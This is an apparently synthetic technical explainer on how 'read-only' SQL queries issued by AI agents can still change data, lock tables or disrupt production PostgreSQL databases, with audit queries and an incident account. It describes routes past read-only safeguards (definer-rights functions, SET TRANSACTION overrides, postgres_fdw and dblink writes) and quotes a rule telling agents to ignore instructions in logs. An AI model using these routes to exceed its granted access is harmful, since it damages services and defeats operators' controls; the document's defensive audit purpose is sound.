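# How read-only queries lock, overload or change production databases

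## What "read-only" means to a database

A database is a program that stores data in tables and answers requests from many users at once. Most widely used databases take those requests in SQL, a language with four main commands: SELECT fetches rows, INSERT adds them, UPDATE changes them and DELETE removes them. A production database is the one a live service depends on, so when it slows down or stops, the service usually does too.

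The belief that read-only access can't do any harm is roughly right about the data but often wrong about the server. Developers now apply it to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and call other programs as they go. A SELECT query that only asks for rows can still hold up other users, exhaust the machine's resources, or run stored code that writes data. Whether it can do so depends on what "read-only" was meant to cover.

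### One request, from the agent to the table

Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in PostgreSQL, an open-source database. The `orders` table has tens of millions of rows and changes constantly. Every checkout inserts a row, and every payment, shipment and refund updates one. Refunds rose last week, and the shop's manager asks an agent why.

A language model only produces text, so it can't reach the data by itself. Between the two sits a tool server, a program that receives the model's SQL, runs it and hands back the result. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The agent might begin with this:

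```sql
SELECT refund_reason, count(*)
FROM orders
WHERE refunded_at >= '2026-11-23'
GROUP BY refund_reason;
```

The tool server needs a database connection to run the query. PostgreSQL uses a separate process for each connection and limits how many it accepts, so applications usually share a limited set of connections, called a connection pool, and borrow one per request. If the agent borrows from the same pool as the checkout and keeps its connection for ten minutes, the checkout has one fewer available during that time.

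Every connection logs in under a role, PostgreSQL's word for an account, which its *Glossary* defines as a collection of access privileges. The role determines which tables the SQL may read or change, and whoever builds the tool server picks the role. *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server* (Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher, 2026) describes a design in which each tool call runs as the signed-in user, so the database's existing rules about which rows that user may see also apply to the agent. A tool server that logs in with one powerful account for everybody is just as easy to build.

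The query then runs inside a transaction, a group of commands that succeed or fail as a unit. *SQL* (2026), a post on The Bit Bucket, a blog about Microsoft's SQL Server, gives the usual example of a money transfer, in which either both the debit and the credit happen or neither does. A lone SELECT gets its own transaction, which ends with the statement. An agent can also open a transaction explicitly and leave it open across many queries.

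Meanwhile, customers keep changing `orders`. PostgreSQL writes a new version of a row at each update and leaves the old one in place, and each query reads from a snapshot, a fixed view of the data as of one moment. By default, every statement takes a new snapshot, so two refund counts a minute apart can differ even within one transaction. Under the stricter REPEATABLE READ setting, the whole transaction keeps the snapshot from its first query. The old copies are called dead row versions. PostgreSQL has to keep each one until no snapshot can need it, and then a clean-up process called vacuum removes it. Because the old versions are kept, readers and writers can mostly work on the same rows without blocking each other, which is a large part of why reading seems harmless.

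PostgreSQL uses locks when one process needs to limit or prevent another's access to something. Even a plain SELECT takes a weak lock on its table. That lock does not block an UPDATE, but it does stop anyone from dropping the table while the query is running.

PostgreSQL records every change to an ordinary table in its write-ahead log (WAL) before it changes the data files, and it replays the log to recover after a crash. The same log can feed a replica, a second server that continuously copies the first (the primary) and answers read queries. The shop could send the agent's query to either server.

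### Four guarantees under one name

Somebody who promises that the shop's agent is "read-only" could mean any of these:

- the statement is a SELECT;
- the account cannot write to tables;
- the query writes nothing to disk;
- the query affects nobody else.

A SELECT statement can change data if it calls a function (a routine stored in the database) that does so. According to PostgreSQL's glossary, SELECT commands normally leave the database alone, but functions inside the query may modify data. People tend to check only that the statement is a SELECT, which doesn't rule this out. Suppose a tool server does this check and then runs the statement under the shop's ordinary application account, which has permission to update. An agent finds a function with a promising name and sends `SELECT recalculate_refunds();`. If the function contains an UPDATE, PostgreSQL carries it out.

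So the shop switches the agent to a SELECT-only role, an account that can read tables but not change them. The refund count can still cause writes to disk. One new way this happens is in version 19, which PostgreSQL (2026) announced on November 19. A query that reads a table can now mark its pages, the fixed-size blocks in which PostgreSQL stores rows, as "all-visible", which reduces the work vacuum has to do later. Each mark is a bit in a small companion file, so the SELECT can change that file without changing any orders.

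The older way comes from how PostgreSQL reuses memory. It reads pages into a shared area of memory, and for a scan of a large table it reuses a small ring of slots there. If the next slot holds a change that has not yet reached the disk, PostgreSQL may first have to write out that change, and possibly its log records. The agent's query can therefore wait while PostgreSQL writes out a change made by a customer's checkout.

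These writes are modest, but SwingBit (2026), in *The Dirty Pages Surprise*, measured far larger ones on MonetDB, a database that stores its data column by column. A plain SELECT that counted the distinct values in one column of 1.6 billion rows took an hour and 13 minutes on a desktop computer with 64 GB of memory. The processor was only about 10% busy, while the disk was completely busy, writing roughly 1.9 GB per second. The benchmark wrote terabytes in total, although the query needed to write only a scratch structure of a few gigabytes at most. For about a quarter of the time, every task on the machine was stalled waiting for the disk.

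The numbers won't apply to the shop, because MonetDB lets the operating system choose which data stays in memory, while PostgreSQL manages a buffer area of its own. But that query would have passed a permission check, even though anyone sharing the computer would have noticed it.

A query can also hold up other people without using the disk. Suppose the agent opens a transaction, counts the refunds in one second, and leaves the transaction open while the manager reads the answer. The weak lock on `orders` stays until the transaction ends. A developer who tries to add a column to the table has to wait until then, and new checkouts may have to wait behind the developer's change. The Bit Bucket explains that SQL Server tries to make each session seem like the database's only user, and that concurrent transactions are one place where this fails. It recommends keeping transactions as short as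 the work allows. An agent that pauses between queries to generate text can't easily follow that advice unless the tool server closes the transaction for it.

### What PostgreSQL refuses in a read-only transaction

PostgreSQL also has a formal mode by this name. Transactions are read/write by default, and a client can declare one READ ONLY at the start. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, the manual page for the command that sets the mode, the database then refuses:

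- INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, MERGE and COPY FROM, if they would write to a table that is not temporary;
- all CREATE, ALTER and DROP commands;
- COMMENT, GRANT, REVOKE and TRUNCATE;
- EXPLAIN ANALYZE and EXECUTE, if the command they would run is itself on the list.

MERGE adds, changes or removes rows depending on a condition, COPY FROM loads rows in bulk, GRANT and REVOKE change permissions, and TRUNCATE empties a table. EXECUTE runs a statement that the client prepared earlier. EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs a statement and reports how PostgreSQL ran it. The exception for temporary tables is fairly harmless to other users, because only the session that owns such a table can see its contents.

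This is much stronger than checking the first word of the query. A function runs in the transaction of the query that called it, so the UPDATE inside `recalculate_refunds()` would now fail, even under the shop's powerful application account.

After the list, the manual page cautions that this is a "high-level notion" of read-only that "does not prevent all writes ...". The 2003 manual, for PostgreSQL 7.4, has nearly the same sentence, without the word "all". "High-level" here means that the definition covers only SQL commands and the data and permissions they would alter, so the database can still tidy its files. The all-visible marks in version 19 are allowed under that definition.

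The mode is also set per transaction, not per account. An administrator can make READ ONLY the default for every new transaction in a session, but a SET TRANSACTION command can override it for any single transaction, and an agent that writes its own SQL can issue that command.

Until this November, PostgreSQL also let a read-only transaction on one server modify rows on another. The `postgres_fdw` extension presents tables on another PostgreSQL server as if they were local, but the session it opened there did not inherit the READ ONLY status. Version 19 passes the status along, according to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026). Organizations that have not upgraded are still exposed to the problem.

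Refusing these commands protects other users only from changed data. It doesn't limit how long a query runs or how much memory it uses. The same manual page describes a case in which a reader can contribute to the failure of somebody else's transaction. At the strictest isolation level, SERIALIZABLE, PostgreSQL ensures that concurrent transactions produce the same result as if they had run one at a time. When a pattern of reads and writes makes that impossible, it rolls one of them back with an error. A read-only transaction can be part of such a pattern. To rule this out, a client has to request a transaction that is SERIALIZABLE, READ ONLY and DEFERRABLE, which may have to wait before it starts. The manual recommends this combination for long reports and backups. Many shops will never have this problem because the default level is the looser READ COMMITTED, but a shop could if it runs both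 its payments and its agent's queries under SERIALIZABLE.

### Read access as an ordinary product feature

Connecting an agent to a live database used to take some custom work. At Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases and related services for app developers, users can now do it through settings. The February issue of Supabase's *Developer Update* (2026) announced an official connector for Anthropic's Claude. The June issue of *Developer Update* (2026) described an official ChatGPT app with 29 tools, including ones for running SQL, changing table definitions and reading live logs. In December, Knight's *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (2026) reported that agents now create 60% of the company's new databases.

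The release most relevant to production came on October 20. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) introduced four ready-made prompts that have a coding agent inspect a live project on a schedule. The suggested schedule has the agent run two hourly checks, one for server errors and connection pressure and another for slow queries, lock waits and long-running sessions. It also has the agent check security findings and the growth of tables and storage daily. At the start of each run, the agent fetches the current detection queries and thresholds, and it reports only what is new or worse. A typical finding would be that server errors passed 1% and doubled from the previous hour. A new tool, `query_logs`, lets the agent run read-only SQL over up to 24 hours of the project's logs per request.

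Eubank and colleagues tell developers to add `read_only=true` to the address of the Supabase tool server, which makes every query run as a read-only PostgreSQL user. Of the four guarantees, this provides "the account cannot write to tables". It is a sound choice because the restriction is part of the database's own permissions, which are harder to get around with clever wording in a query. The prompts also tell the agent to ignore any instructions in log messages or query results, which is sensible, but an instruction to a model is a much weaker safeguard than a permission.

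The setting does not cover what a query does to other users, though the rest of the release suggests that Supabase's engineers know sessions often interfere with each other. It includes a dashboard page that shows which sessions are blocked, which sit idle inside an open transaction and which one holds the lock. A person can cancel a query or terminate its connection from that page, but somebody has to be looking at it. Eubank and colleagues point out that a scheduled run can't stop to ask for approval, and they advise developers to approve in advance only the read-only tools that a prompt needs. The shop's agent may therefore run any query those tools accept at three in the morning, and if one holds up the checkout, the first report may come from the agent's own check for lock waits an hour later.

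## Check whether a SELECT can change data

In PostgreSQL, a statement that starts with SELECT or WITH can use up an order number, write to a table, create a new table or disconnect another user. Most of these effects come from functions, whose names may not reveal them. The runnable examples below do little or no harm on the shop's database, but a test copy is a better place to try them.

### Order numbers

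The shop's order numbers come from a sequence, a counter stored in the database. Each checkout calls `nextval()`, which advances the counter and returns the new number. Any other role with permission can call it too. If the manager asks what the next order number will be, an agent might well try this:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT nextval('orders_id_seq');   -- returns 48210377
ROLLBACK;
SELECT nextval('orders_id_seq');   -- returns 48210378
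```

ROLLBACK undoes a transaction's changes to tables, but it doesn't return the sequence number it took. If it did, and a checkout took 48210378 while the agent's transaction was still open, PostgreSQL would have to either issue a lower number after a higher one or make every checkout wait for the agent's transaction to end. PostgreSQL avoids both problems by never taking numbers back, which leaves gaps in the sequence.

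One skipped number rarely matters, unless the shop's accountant expects unbroken invoice numbers. But `SELECT nextval('orders_id_seq') FROM orders` calls `nextval` once per row, so with 40 million orders it uses 40 million numbers. An ordinary integer column can't hold a value above 2,147,483,647. About fifty such queries would push the sequence past that limit, and checkouts would then fail.

The related function `setval()` sets the counter to any value. If somebody sets it back to 1, the next checkout receives an `id` that an old order already has, and the insert fails. Each failed attempt advances the counter by one, so customers would keep getting errors until an administrator moved the counter forward. The safe way to answer the manager is to run `SELECT last_value FROM orders_id_seq`, which reads the counter without advancing it.

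PostgreSQL requires USAGE or UPDATE permission on a sequence for `nextval()`, and UPDATE for `setval()`. SELECT permission only allows reading the last value. A SELECT-only role therefore can't change a sequence with these functions unless somebody has granted it all permissions on sequences, which people sometimes do to silence an error message.

A read-only transaction also refuses both calls, although neither appears in the manual's list of refused commands. Kapila (2026), in *pgsql*, a notice of a change to PostgreSQL's code, explained that `setval()` explicitly checks for read-only mode. This check had caused the background workers that copy sequence values between servers to fail whenever an administrator had made read-only the default. The workers that copy table rows kept working because they write directly to table storage, without calling a function that makes the check. PostgreSQL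 thus enforces read-only mode through checks at particular points in its code, and an extension written in C could in principle write data through code that has no such check.

### Functions that write

PostgreSQL classifies functions by volatility. An IMMUTABLE function always returns the same result for the same input, and a STABLE one does so within a single statement. A VOLATILE function may return a different result on each call or have side effects. VOLATILE is the default, so many harmless functions are labelled VOLATILE, including `random()`.

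Suppose a developer at the shop wants to know how often people ask for refund figures, and has the function keep a log:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION refund_total(since date) RETURNS bigint
LANGUAGE sql AS $$
  INSERT INTO report_log (asked_at) VALUES (now());
  SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE refunded_at >= since;
$$;

SELECT refund_total('2026-11-23');
```

The agent receives a count, and `report_log` gains a row that the result doesn't show. A view, which is a stored query that users read like a table, can also hide the function call. After `CREATE VIEW refunds_this_week AS SELECT refund_total('2026-11-23')`, the agent can add a log row by reading from `refunds_this_week`.

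How often such a function runs depends on its position in the query and sometimes on the query plan, the steps PostgreSQL chooses to run the query. A volatile function in a WHERE clause may run once for every row that PostgreSQL examines, which can be far more rows than the query returns. The PostgreSQL wiki's *PostgreSQL 19 Open Items*, where developers track problems in a coming release, lists a bug of this sort. A new optimization, which does part of the counting before a join, evaluated a volatile join condition once per group of rows. The developers fixed the bug before the second release candidate, but relying on a side effect to happen exactly once per row is still risky.

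A function labeled STABLE or IMMUTABLE can still change data. PostgreSQL refuses to run an INSERT or UPDATE written directly inside such a function, but it doesn't stop the function from calling a volatile one that contains such a statement. For example, a STABLE wrapper around `refund_total()` would still add rows to the log.

Some functions act outside the database. The `http` extension adds functions that send web requests, so a SELECT can trigger an action at a payment provider. PostgreSQL can't undo the request if the transaction later fails.

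### Functions that borrow their owner's permissions

If the agent's role can only read tables, `refund_total()` fails for it with a "permission denied" error on `report_log`. By default a function runs with the caller's permissions. One command changes that:

```sql
ALTER FUNCTION refund_total(date) SECURITY DEFINER;
```

Now the function runs with the permissions of its owner, the developer, who is allowed to write to the log. The agent's call inserts the row, although nobody has granted the agent permission to insert anything. This kind of function, called a definer-rights function, has good uses. For example, the shop might let support staff cancel an order through a function that checks the order hasn't shipped, without letting them update `orders` directly.

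PostgreSQL also lets every role execute new functions by default, which makes this a problem for an agent. Even a careful administrator can set up a SELECT-only role without realizing that it can cancel orders by calling a function, because no one explicitly granted it that permission.

Views mix two sets of permissions. By default, PostgreSQL uses the view owner's permissions to read the underlying tables, but runs functions in the view as if the caller had called them directly. So if a view calls `refund_total()`, the agent's query on that view fails with the original version of the function, but succeeds and changes data once the function has definer rights.

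A badly written definer-rights function can also do more than its author intended. If its code refers to `report_log` without naming a schema (a named group of tables), PostgreSQL searches for the table at run time, normally starting with the caller's temporary tables. An agent that can create temporary tables could therefore create its own `report_log` and have the function use that instead. Here that would only misdirect a log entry, but it would be serious in a function that looks up who may cancel an order. Setting the search path in the function's definition, with temporary tables last, prevents this.

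### Writes in the statement itself

PostgreSQL also accepts writes that involve no function. A WITH clause normally names a subquery for the main query to use, but PostgreSQL allows an INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE or MERGE there too:

```sql
WITH touched AS (
  UPDATE orders SET refund_reason = refund_reason WHERE id = 1001
)
SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE refunded_at >= '2026-11-23';
```

This UPDATE sets a column to its existing value, so order 1001 looks the same afterwards. PostgreSQL still writes a new version of the row and runs any triggers (functions the shop has attached to updates on that table). This happens even though the main query never mentions `touched`, because PostgreSQL runs a write in a WITH clause exactly once and to completion, regardless of how much of its result the main query uses. It runs a SELECT in a WITH clause only as far as the main query needs its rows.

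The result can also hide the change, because all parts of the statement read from the same snapshot. If the UPDATE had cleared the refund date, the count would still include order 1001. An agent that checked for changes by reading the rows in the same statement would find none.

SELECT INTO is easier to miss. In PostgreSQL it creates a table and fills it with the query's result:

```sql
SELECT id, refund_reason INTO TEMPORARY refund_sample
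FROM orders WHERE refunded_at >= '2026-11-23';
```

The temporary table is dropped when the session ends. Without the word TEMPORARY, the table stays, takes up disk space and belongs to the agent's role. It also lacks the original's access rules, so any limits the shop has set on which rows of `orders` each user may see don't apply to the copy.

The UPDATE in a WITH clause needs UPDATE permission on the table, which a SELECT-only role should not have. SELECT INTO needs the right to create tables in a schema if the new table is permanent. New databases in PostgreSQL 15 and later don't give every role that right in the default schema, `public`, but a database that the shop has upgraded from an older version probably still does. A SELECT-only role can normally create the temporary table in the example, because that needs only the TEMPORARY privilege on the database, which PostgreSQL gives every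 role by default.

### Functions that act on the server

PostgreSQL's administrators do much of their work through functions, which they call with SELECT. This one ends the session that runs it:

```sql
SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pg_backend_pid());
```

`SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)` can end another user's session and roll back its open transaction. A role can do this without administrator rights if the other session belongs to the same role. An agent that logs in with the shop's application account can therefore disconnect every checkout. If agents share a separate account, one could still disconnect the others.

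Resetting statistics can delay vacuuming. `pg_stat_reset()` sets the database's activity counters to zero, and PostgreSQL uses some of them to decide when a table needs vacuuming. After a reset, autovacuum may wait too long to vacuum `orders`, while dead row versions accumulate. By default, only superusers can call the function, but they can grant others permission.

A replication slot is a bookmark that tells the server how far a replica or other consumer has read in the write-ahead log. PostgreSQL keeps all the log after the bookmark, so a slot that nobody reads from can eventually fill the disk, unless an administrator has set a limit. This example is harmless because the slot reserves no log and vanishes when the session ends:

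```sql
SELECT pg_create_physical_replication_slot('audit_demo', false, true);
```

In version 19, creating a slot can also change how the whole server logs. Logical slots, which pass on row changes instead of raw file changes, need a more detailed log. Previously, you couldn't create one on a server with the default setting. According to PostgreSQL's release notes, the server can now turn on the extra detail automatically when needed. The PostgreSQL wiki lists a request for a way to block this, which the developers classed as "not a bug" because creating slots requires the REPLICATION privilege, whose holder can already read all data and hold back clean-up. An agent's role should therefore never have that privilege.

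A read-only transaction doesn't block any of these calls, because none of them runs a command it forbids. It also doesn't block `set_config()`, which changes a session's settings and can switch the default for later transactions back to read/write.

### A read-only transaction that wrote on another server

A SELECT's effects are harder to predict when `postgres_fdw` passes it to a second server. Suppose the shop's warehouse has its own PostgreSQL database, which the shop reads through a foreign table (one whose rows are on another server) called `parcels`. That foreign table may point to a view that calls a function to mark each parcel as checked.

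Before version 19, this is what happened when an agent read it:

1. The tool server opened a READ ONLY transaction on the shop's server, and the agent sent `SELECT * FROM parcels`.
2. The shop's server found only a SELECT and allowed it.
3. `postgres_fdw` opened a transaction on the warehouse's server without passing on the READ ONLY status, so it was read/write.
4. The warehouse's server ran the view's function, including its UPDATE.
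5. The shop's transaction committed, `postgres_fdw` committed the remote one, and the change was permanent.

Etsuro Fujita, the PostgreSQL developer who reported this, demonstrated it in *Options to control remote transactions’ access/deferrable modes in postgres_fdw* (2025) with a function that doubles the text in every row. A SELECT on rows holding "foo" and "bar" returned "foofoo" and "barbar", and the change stayed in the table. An INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE aimed directly at a foreign table already failed in a read-only transaction, so only writes hidden behind a remote view got through. The demonstration used a loopback connection, in which the "remote" server is the local one, so a read-only transaction could even change its own database.

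In March 2025, Fujita proposed an optional setting that would pass the status along. Two other developers, Ashutosh Bapat and Tom Lane, objected to making it optional. Lane argued that a lot of code has to work under whatever setting someone else has chosen, so two possible behaviors are harder to reason about than one. Bapat wasn't sure at first that the existing behavior was a problem. Fujita then turned the option into a fixed rule and added it to PostgreSQL on June 1, 2025. The issue had existed since the extension first appeared, but Fujita noted in the commit message that no one had reported it from the field. A week later Fujita (2025) withdrew the change because the developers had concluded that it was a new feature and had missed the feature deadline.

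When Fujita proposed again, for version 19, that read-only transactions should not be able to write to other servers through `postgres_fdw`, Masao Fujii raised a better objection. Transactions on a replica are always read-only, so the rule would block all such writes from replicas. Some users might depend on them and would have no setting to allow them. Bapat replied that people who expect a read-only transaction on the primary to protect foreign data will expect the same on a replica, and doubted that many people used replicas for such writes. For an agent, Bapat's view seems clearly right, because before version 19 an agent confined to a replica could change data on another server.

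Fujita (2026) committed the change on April 5, and PostgreSQL listed it among the incompatibilities in version 19. The change leaves two intentional gaps. First, a login trigger, which runs when a session starts, can still write on the remote server. Fujita considered this reasonable given what people use such triggers for. Second, Fujita pointed users who need the old behavior to `dblink`, another extension for querying remote servers. An agent that can execute the `dblink` functions can send any SQL that the remote account permits.

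On September 10, with version 19 in testing, Fujii (2026), in *postgres_fdw*, reported five problems with the change. Two of them let a write through:

- **Existing cursors.** A cursor lets a client fetch a query's rows in batches. If a transaction opens a cursor on a foreign table and then switches to READ ONLY, later fetches still run read/write on the remote server.
- **Deferred triggers.** If a transaction inserts a row into a foreign table and then switches to READ ONLY, a remote trigger that waits until commit can still write.

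Both need a transaction that starts as read/write and later switches to read-only. A tool server that declares READ ONLY when it opens the transaction should avoid them, but one that lets the agent open its own transactions might not.

The other three are about correctness and availability. `postgres_fdw` doesn't explicitly request READ WRITE for ordinary transactions, so the remote server's default applies, contrary to the documentation. Queries to servers running version 9.0 or older can fail with a syntax error. In one unusual sequence over a loopback connection, the local transaction and the remote query wait for each other and never finish. Fujii wasn't sure whether this was a bug or an operator's mistake.

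Fujita replied the same day, promising to look into the report, and added it to the list of open items for version 19. What happened next is unclear. After the release, the PostgreSQL wiki's list had no open issues left, but Fujii's report wasn't among the resolved ones either, or among those that the developers had decided not to fix. A shop that depends on this protection should test its own installation with a remote function that writes to a scratch table:

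```sql
BEGIN;
DECLARE parcel_rows CURSOR FOR SELECT * FROM parcels;
SET TRANSACTION READ ONLY;
FETCH ALL FROM parcel_rows;
COMMIT;
```

If the scratch table has a new row afterwards, the cursor problem is still there.

### Other databases

A SELECT can also advance a sequence in Microsoft SQL Server and Oracle, but the permissions differ. In SQL Server, `SELECT NEXT VALUE FOR order_numbers` takes a number that a rollback doesn't return, and the caller needs UPDATE permission on the sequence. In Oracle, `SELECT order_numbers.NEXTVAL FROM dual` does the same but needs only SELECT permission, so an account with only SELECT permissions can advance a counter if one of them is on a sequence.

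Unlike PostgreSQL, SQL Server doesn't let user-defined functions modify tables, which prevents most of the hidden writes described above. Its SELECT INTO does create a table, as in PostgreSQL. Oracle normally raises an error if a function called from a SELECT tries to change data, but a developer can mark the function as an autonomous transaction. The function then runs and commits in its own transaction, so its changes remain even if the calling transaction rolls back. Oracle functions also run with their owner's permissions unless the developer chooses otherwise.

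MySQL is closer to PostgreSQL. A stored function can insert, update or delete rows, and if `refund_total` does so, `SELECT refund_total('2026-11-23')` makes those changes. MySQL also uses definer rights by default. It is looser than PostgreSQL in that it doesn't enforce the READS SQL DATA label on a function, so an audit can't rely on that label. MySQL's `SELECT ... INTO OUTFILE` writes the result to a file on the server, rather than to a new table, if the account has the FILE privilege.

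As in PostgreSQL, administrators of Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse, can call system functions through SELECT. `SYSTEM$CANCEL_QUERY` stops a running query and `SYSTEM$ABORT_SESSION` ends a session, if the caller has the required privileges.

MongoDB stores documents and doesn't use SQL, so a check for the word SELECT has no meaning there. Its usual tool for reports is `aggregate`, which passes documents through a series of stages. The final stage can write:

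```javascript
db.orders.aggregate([
  { $match: { refunded: true } },
  { $out: "refund_sample" }
])
```

`$out` writes the results to a collection, MongoDB's equivalent of a table, and replaces any existing collection of that name. `$merge` inserts the results into an existing collection or updates the documents there. A tool server that treats every `aggregate` call as a read would allow both, and only the account's permissions could stop them.

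### Auditing the shop's schema

A reviewer can find out in an afternoon what an agent's queries can access, even though it's impossible to inspect every query the agent will write. The procedure below is for PostgreSQL and a role called `shop_agent`. An administrator should run it, because ordinary roles can't see some of the details.

**List the functions.** This query finds every function outside PostgreSQL's own catalog that the role may execute, with the riskiest at the top:

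```sql
SELECT p.oid::regprocedure AS function,
       p.provolatile       AS volatility,
       p.prosecdef         AS definer_rights,
       p.proowner::regrole AS owner,
       l.lanname           AS language,
       p.proconfig         AS settings
FROM pg_proc p
JOIN pg_language l ON l.oid = p.prolang
WHERE p.pronamespace <> 'pg_catalog'::regnamespace
  AND has_function_privilege('shop_agent', p.oid, 'EXECUTE')
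ORDER BY p.prosecdef DESC, p.provolatile DESC;
```

Volatility appears as `v`, `s` or `i`. The reviewer should read the code of every definer-rights function, whatever its volatility, and check what its owner is allowed to do. A function owned by a superuser in effect runs as a superuser. If the `settings` column for a definer-rights function is empty, the author didn't fix its search path. The reviewer should then read the volatile functions that run with the caller's permissions, followed by any stable ones that call them. The review should include functions in schemas that the role can't use, because a view can still call them on the role's behalf.

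**Check sequences and special privileges.** PostgreSQL lets everyone call `nextval()` and `pg_terminate_backend()`, and decides inside the function whether the caller may do what it asks. The function list can't settle these cases, so they need two more queries:

```sql
SELECT seqrelid::regclass FROM pg_sequence
WHERE has_sequence_privilege('shop_agent', seqrelid, 'USAGE, UPDATE');

SELECT rolname, rolsuper, rolreplication FROM pg_roles
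WHERE pg_has_role('shop_agent', oid, 'MEMBER');
```

Ideally, the first query returns nothing and the second returns only `shop_agent`, with false in both columns. Membership in `pg_signal_backend` would let the agent end other roles' sessions. An administrator may also have granted access to a restricted built-in function, such as `pg_stat_reset()`, by name. Running the function query on `pg_catalog`, limited to rows where `proacl` is not null, will show such grants.

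**Trace the views.** PostgreSQL records which functions a view depends on:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT r.ev_class::regclass     AS view,
                d.refobjid::regprocedure AS function
FROM pg_depend d
JOIN pg_rewrite r ON r.oid = d.objid
WHERE d.classid = 'pg_rewrite'::regclass
  AND d.refclassid = 'pg_proc'::regclass;
```

The query covers all views because a view that the agent is allowed to read can draw on one that it isn't. It misses built-in functions, for which PostgreSQL keeps no such record, so the reviewer should also search the view definitions for names like `nextval`. Row-level security policies, which control which rows a user can see, are stored in `pg_policy`. They can also call functions, and they run on an ordinary SELECT from a table.

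**Follow the foreign tables.** The last query shows where each one leads:

```sql
SELECT f.ftrelid::regclass AS foreign_table,
       s.srvname, s.srvoptions, f.ftoptions
FROM pg_foreign_table f
JOIN pg_foreign_server s ON s.oid = f.ftserver;
```

For each server in the result, the reviewer has to find the account that `postgres_fdw` logs in with and repeat the audit on that server for that account, because the permissions of `shop_agent` don't apply on the remote server. If another team owns the warehouse's database, this step may take longer than all the others combined.

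The results go out of date with the next deployment, because PostgreSQL lets every role execute new functions unless an administrator has changed that default. Revoking a function from `shop_agent` alone has no effect while the grant to PUBLIC, which covers all roles, is in place. It's worth saving the function list and comparing it after every schema change.

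## Check which locks a query takes and who has to wait

A plain SELECT takes an ACCESS SHARE lock on its table. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, this lock conflicts with only one of the eight kinds of table lock, ACCESS EXCLUSIVE. Commands that need sole access to the table take that lock, such as DROP TABLE, TRUNCATE and many forms of ALTER TABLE.

An administrator can list the locks a query needs without running it:

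```sql
BEGIN;
EXPLAIN SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE refunded_at >= '2026-11-23';
SELECT relation::regclass, mode, fastpath
FROM pg_locks
WHERE pid = pg_backend_pid() AND locktype = 'relation';
ROLLBACK;
```

PostgreSQL takes these locks while planning a query, so EXPLAIN takes them too, even though it doesn't run the query. The check misses any tables that a function in the query would lock when called.

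The result will include every index on `orders`, even those the query doesn't use. The Build's *Sixteen Locks Ought to Be Enough for Anybody* (2026) explains that the planner has to open each index to check whether it would help, so a query on a table with a primary key and 20 other indexes takes 22 locks. Through version 17, each connection could record 16 weak locks in its own memory and had to put the rest in a lock table that all connections share. When a few hundred connections run thousands of such queries per second, they start to wait for access to that shared table, even if each query fetches a single row. Since version 18, raising a configuration setting lets each connection record more weak locks in its own memory. One agent is unlikely to cause this problem, but a large team of agents sending small queries to a heavily indexed table could contribute to it.

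### How a report and a schema change can stop the shop

The more common danger is a lock queue, the line of statements waiting to lock a table. Suppose the agent starts a report that reads `orders` for 20 minutes.

1. At minute 0, the report takes ACCESS SHARE on `orders`. Customers notice nothing.
2. At minute 2, a developer adds a column. ALTER TABLE asks for ACCESS EXCLUSIVE, which conflicts with the report's lock, so it waits.
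3. A moment later, a customer opens a page that reads `orders`. This query needs only ACCESS SHARE, which is compatible with the report's lock. But PostgreSQL also compares each new request with those already waiting, and this one conflicts with the developer's. The customer's query joins the queue behind ALTER TABLE.
4. Every later query on `orders` does the same, including the checkout's inserts.

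PostgreSQL makes new queries wait behind the ALTER TABLE because a busy table would otherwise always have some reader on it, and the developer might never get the lock.

Suppose the shop sends 200 queries per second to `orders` through a pool of 100 connections. Each waiting query keeps its connection, so the pool runs out after 0.5 seconds, or sooner if some connections were already busy. From then on, even pages that don't query `orders` fail because they can't get a connection. The report still has 18 minutes to run, during which another 216,000 queries on `orders` would arrive. When the report ends, the ALTER TABLE will probably finish within milliseconds and the queue will clear.

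Either statement alone would have been harmless. The cause is hard to spot on a dashboard because waiting queries use almost no processor time. The agent may not notice a problem either, because its transaction already holds ACCESS SHARE on `orders` and PostgreSQL lets it read the table again immediately while other sessions wait.

This query shows who is waiting for whom:

```sql
SELECT w.pid AS waiting, w.query AS waiting_query,
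       b.pid AS blocker, b.state, b.application_name,
       now() - b.xact_start AS open_for
FROM pg_stat_activity w
JOIN pg_stat_activity b ON b.pid = ANY (pg_blocking_pids(w.pid));
```

In this example, most rows would show the ALTER TABLE as the blocker, and only the ALTER TABLE's row would show the report. Canceling either one unblocks the customers' queries, but canceling the ALTER TABLE also lets the report finish. Developers can avoid most of the damage by setting a lock timeout, which cancels a schema change after it has waited a few seconds for a lock.

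### A four-hour query at Render

Something similar happened in February 2024 at Render, a company that hosts applications and databases (Fritz, 2024, *PostgreSQL Stories*). Deployments to its staging system, where it tests new code, had been stuck for hours. This also blocked releases to production, because every production build had to pass through staging. The deployment step that changed the database's structure had hung in each of the last five attempts.

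The engineers first suspected their own new code. Then they noticed that the oldest open transaction, normally a few seconds old, had been open for more than four hours. It was running a SELECT with LIMIT 1 that joined two sources, with indexes on both sides of the join. The query was still reading from disk, so it wasn't waiting for another session.

One of the two sources was a view that the deployment was trying to replace, which requires an exclusive lock on the view. Every retry had added another CREATE OR REPLACE VIEW statement. When the engineers looked, the SELECT was blocking two of these statements, one of which was also blocking the other. Other queries kept working, probably because few people use staging and few of their queries needed that view.

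The team took a while to trace the SELECT. They searched their application's code and found nothing that would produce it. An engineer had typed it by hand to check whether some data existed, pressed Ctrl+C when it took too long, and moved on. According to Fritz, Ctrl+C stopped only the reading of the result, and the server kept running the query. But PostgreSQL's command-line program normally sends the server a cancel request on Ctrl+C, so that request may have failed or got lost on the way. Once the team terminated the query, the deployment went through almost immediately.

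An agent's tool server can end up in the same situation if it stops waiting for a slow query without canceling it on the database server. Fritz notes that the team could have skipped the search by looking at the user and application names that PostgreSQL keeps for each connection. A tool server should therefore set `application_name` to a value that identifies the agent and, ideally, the task.

### Transactions left open while the model reasons

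The agent can cause a lock queue even with fast queries, because its table locks last until the transaction ends. If the model takes two minutes between queries in the same transaction, an ALTER TABLE that arrives in that time has to wait, and the connection pool fills up half a second later.

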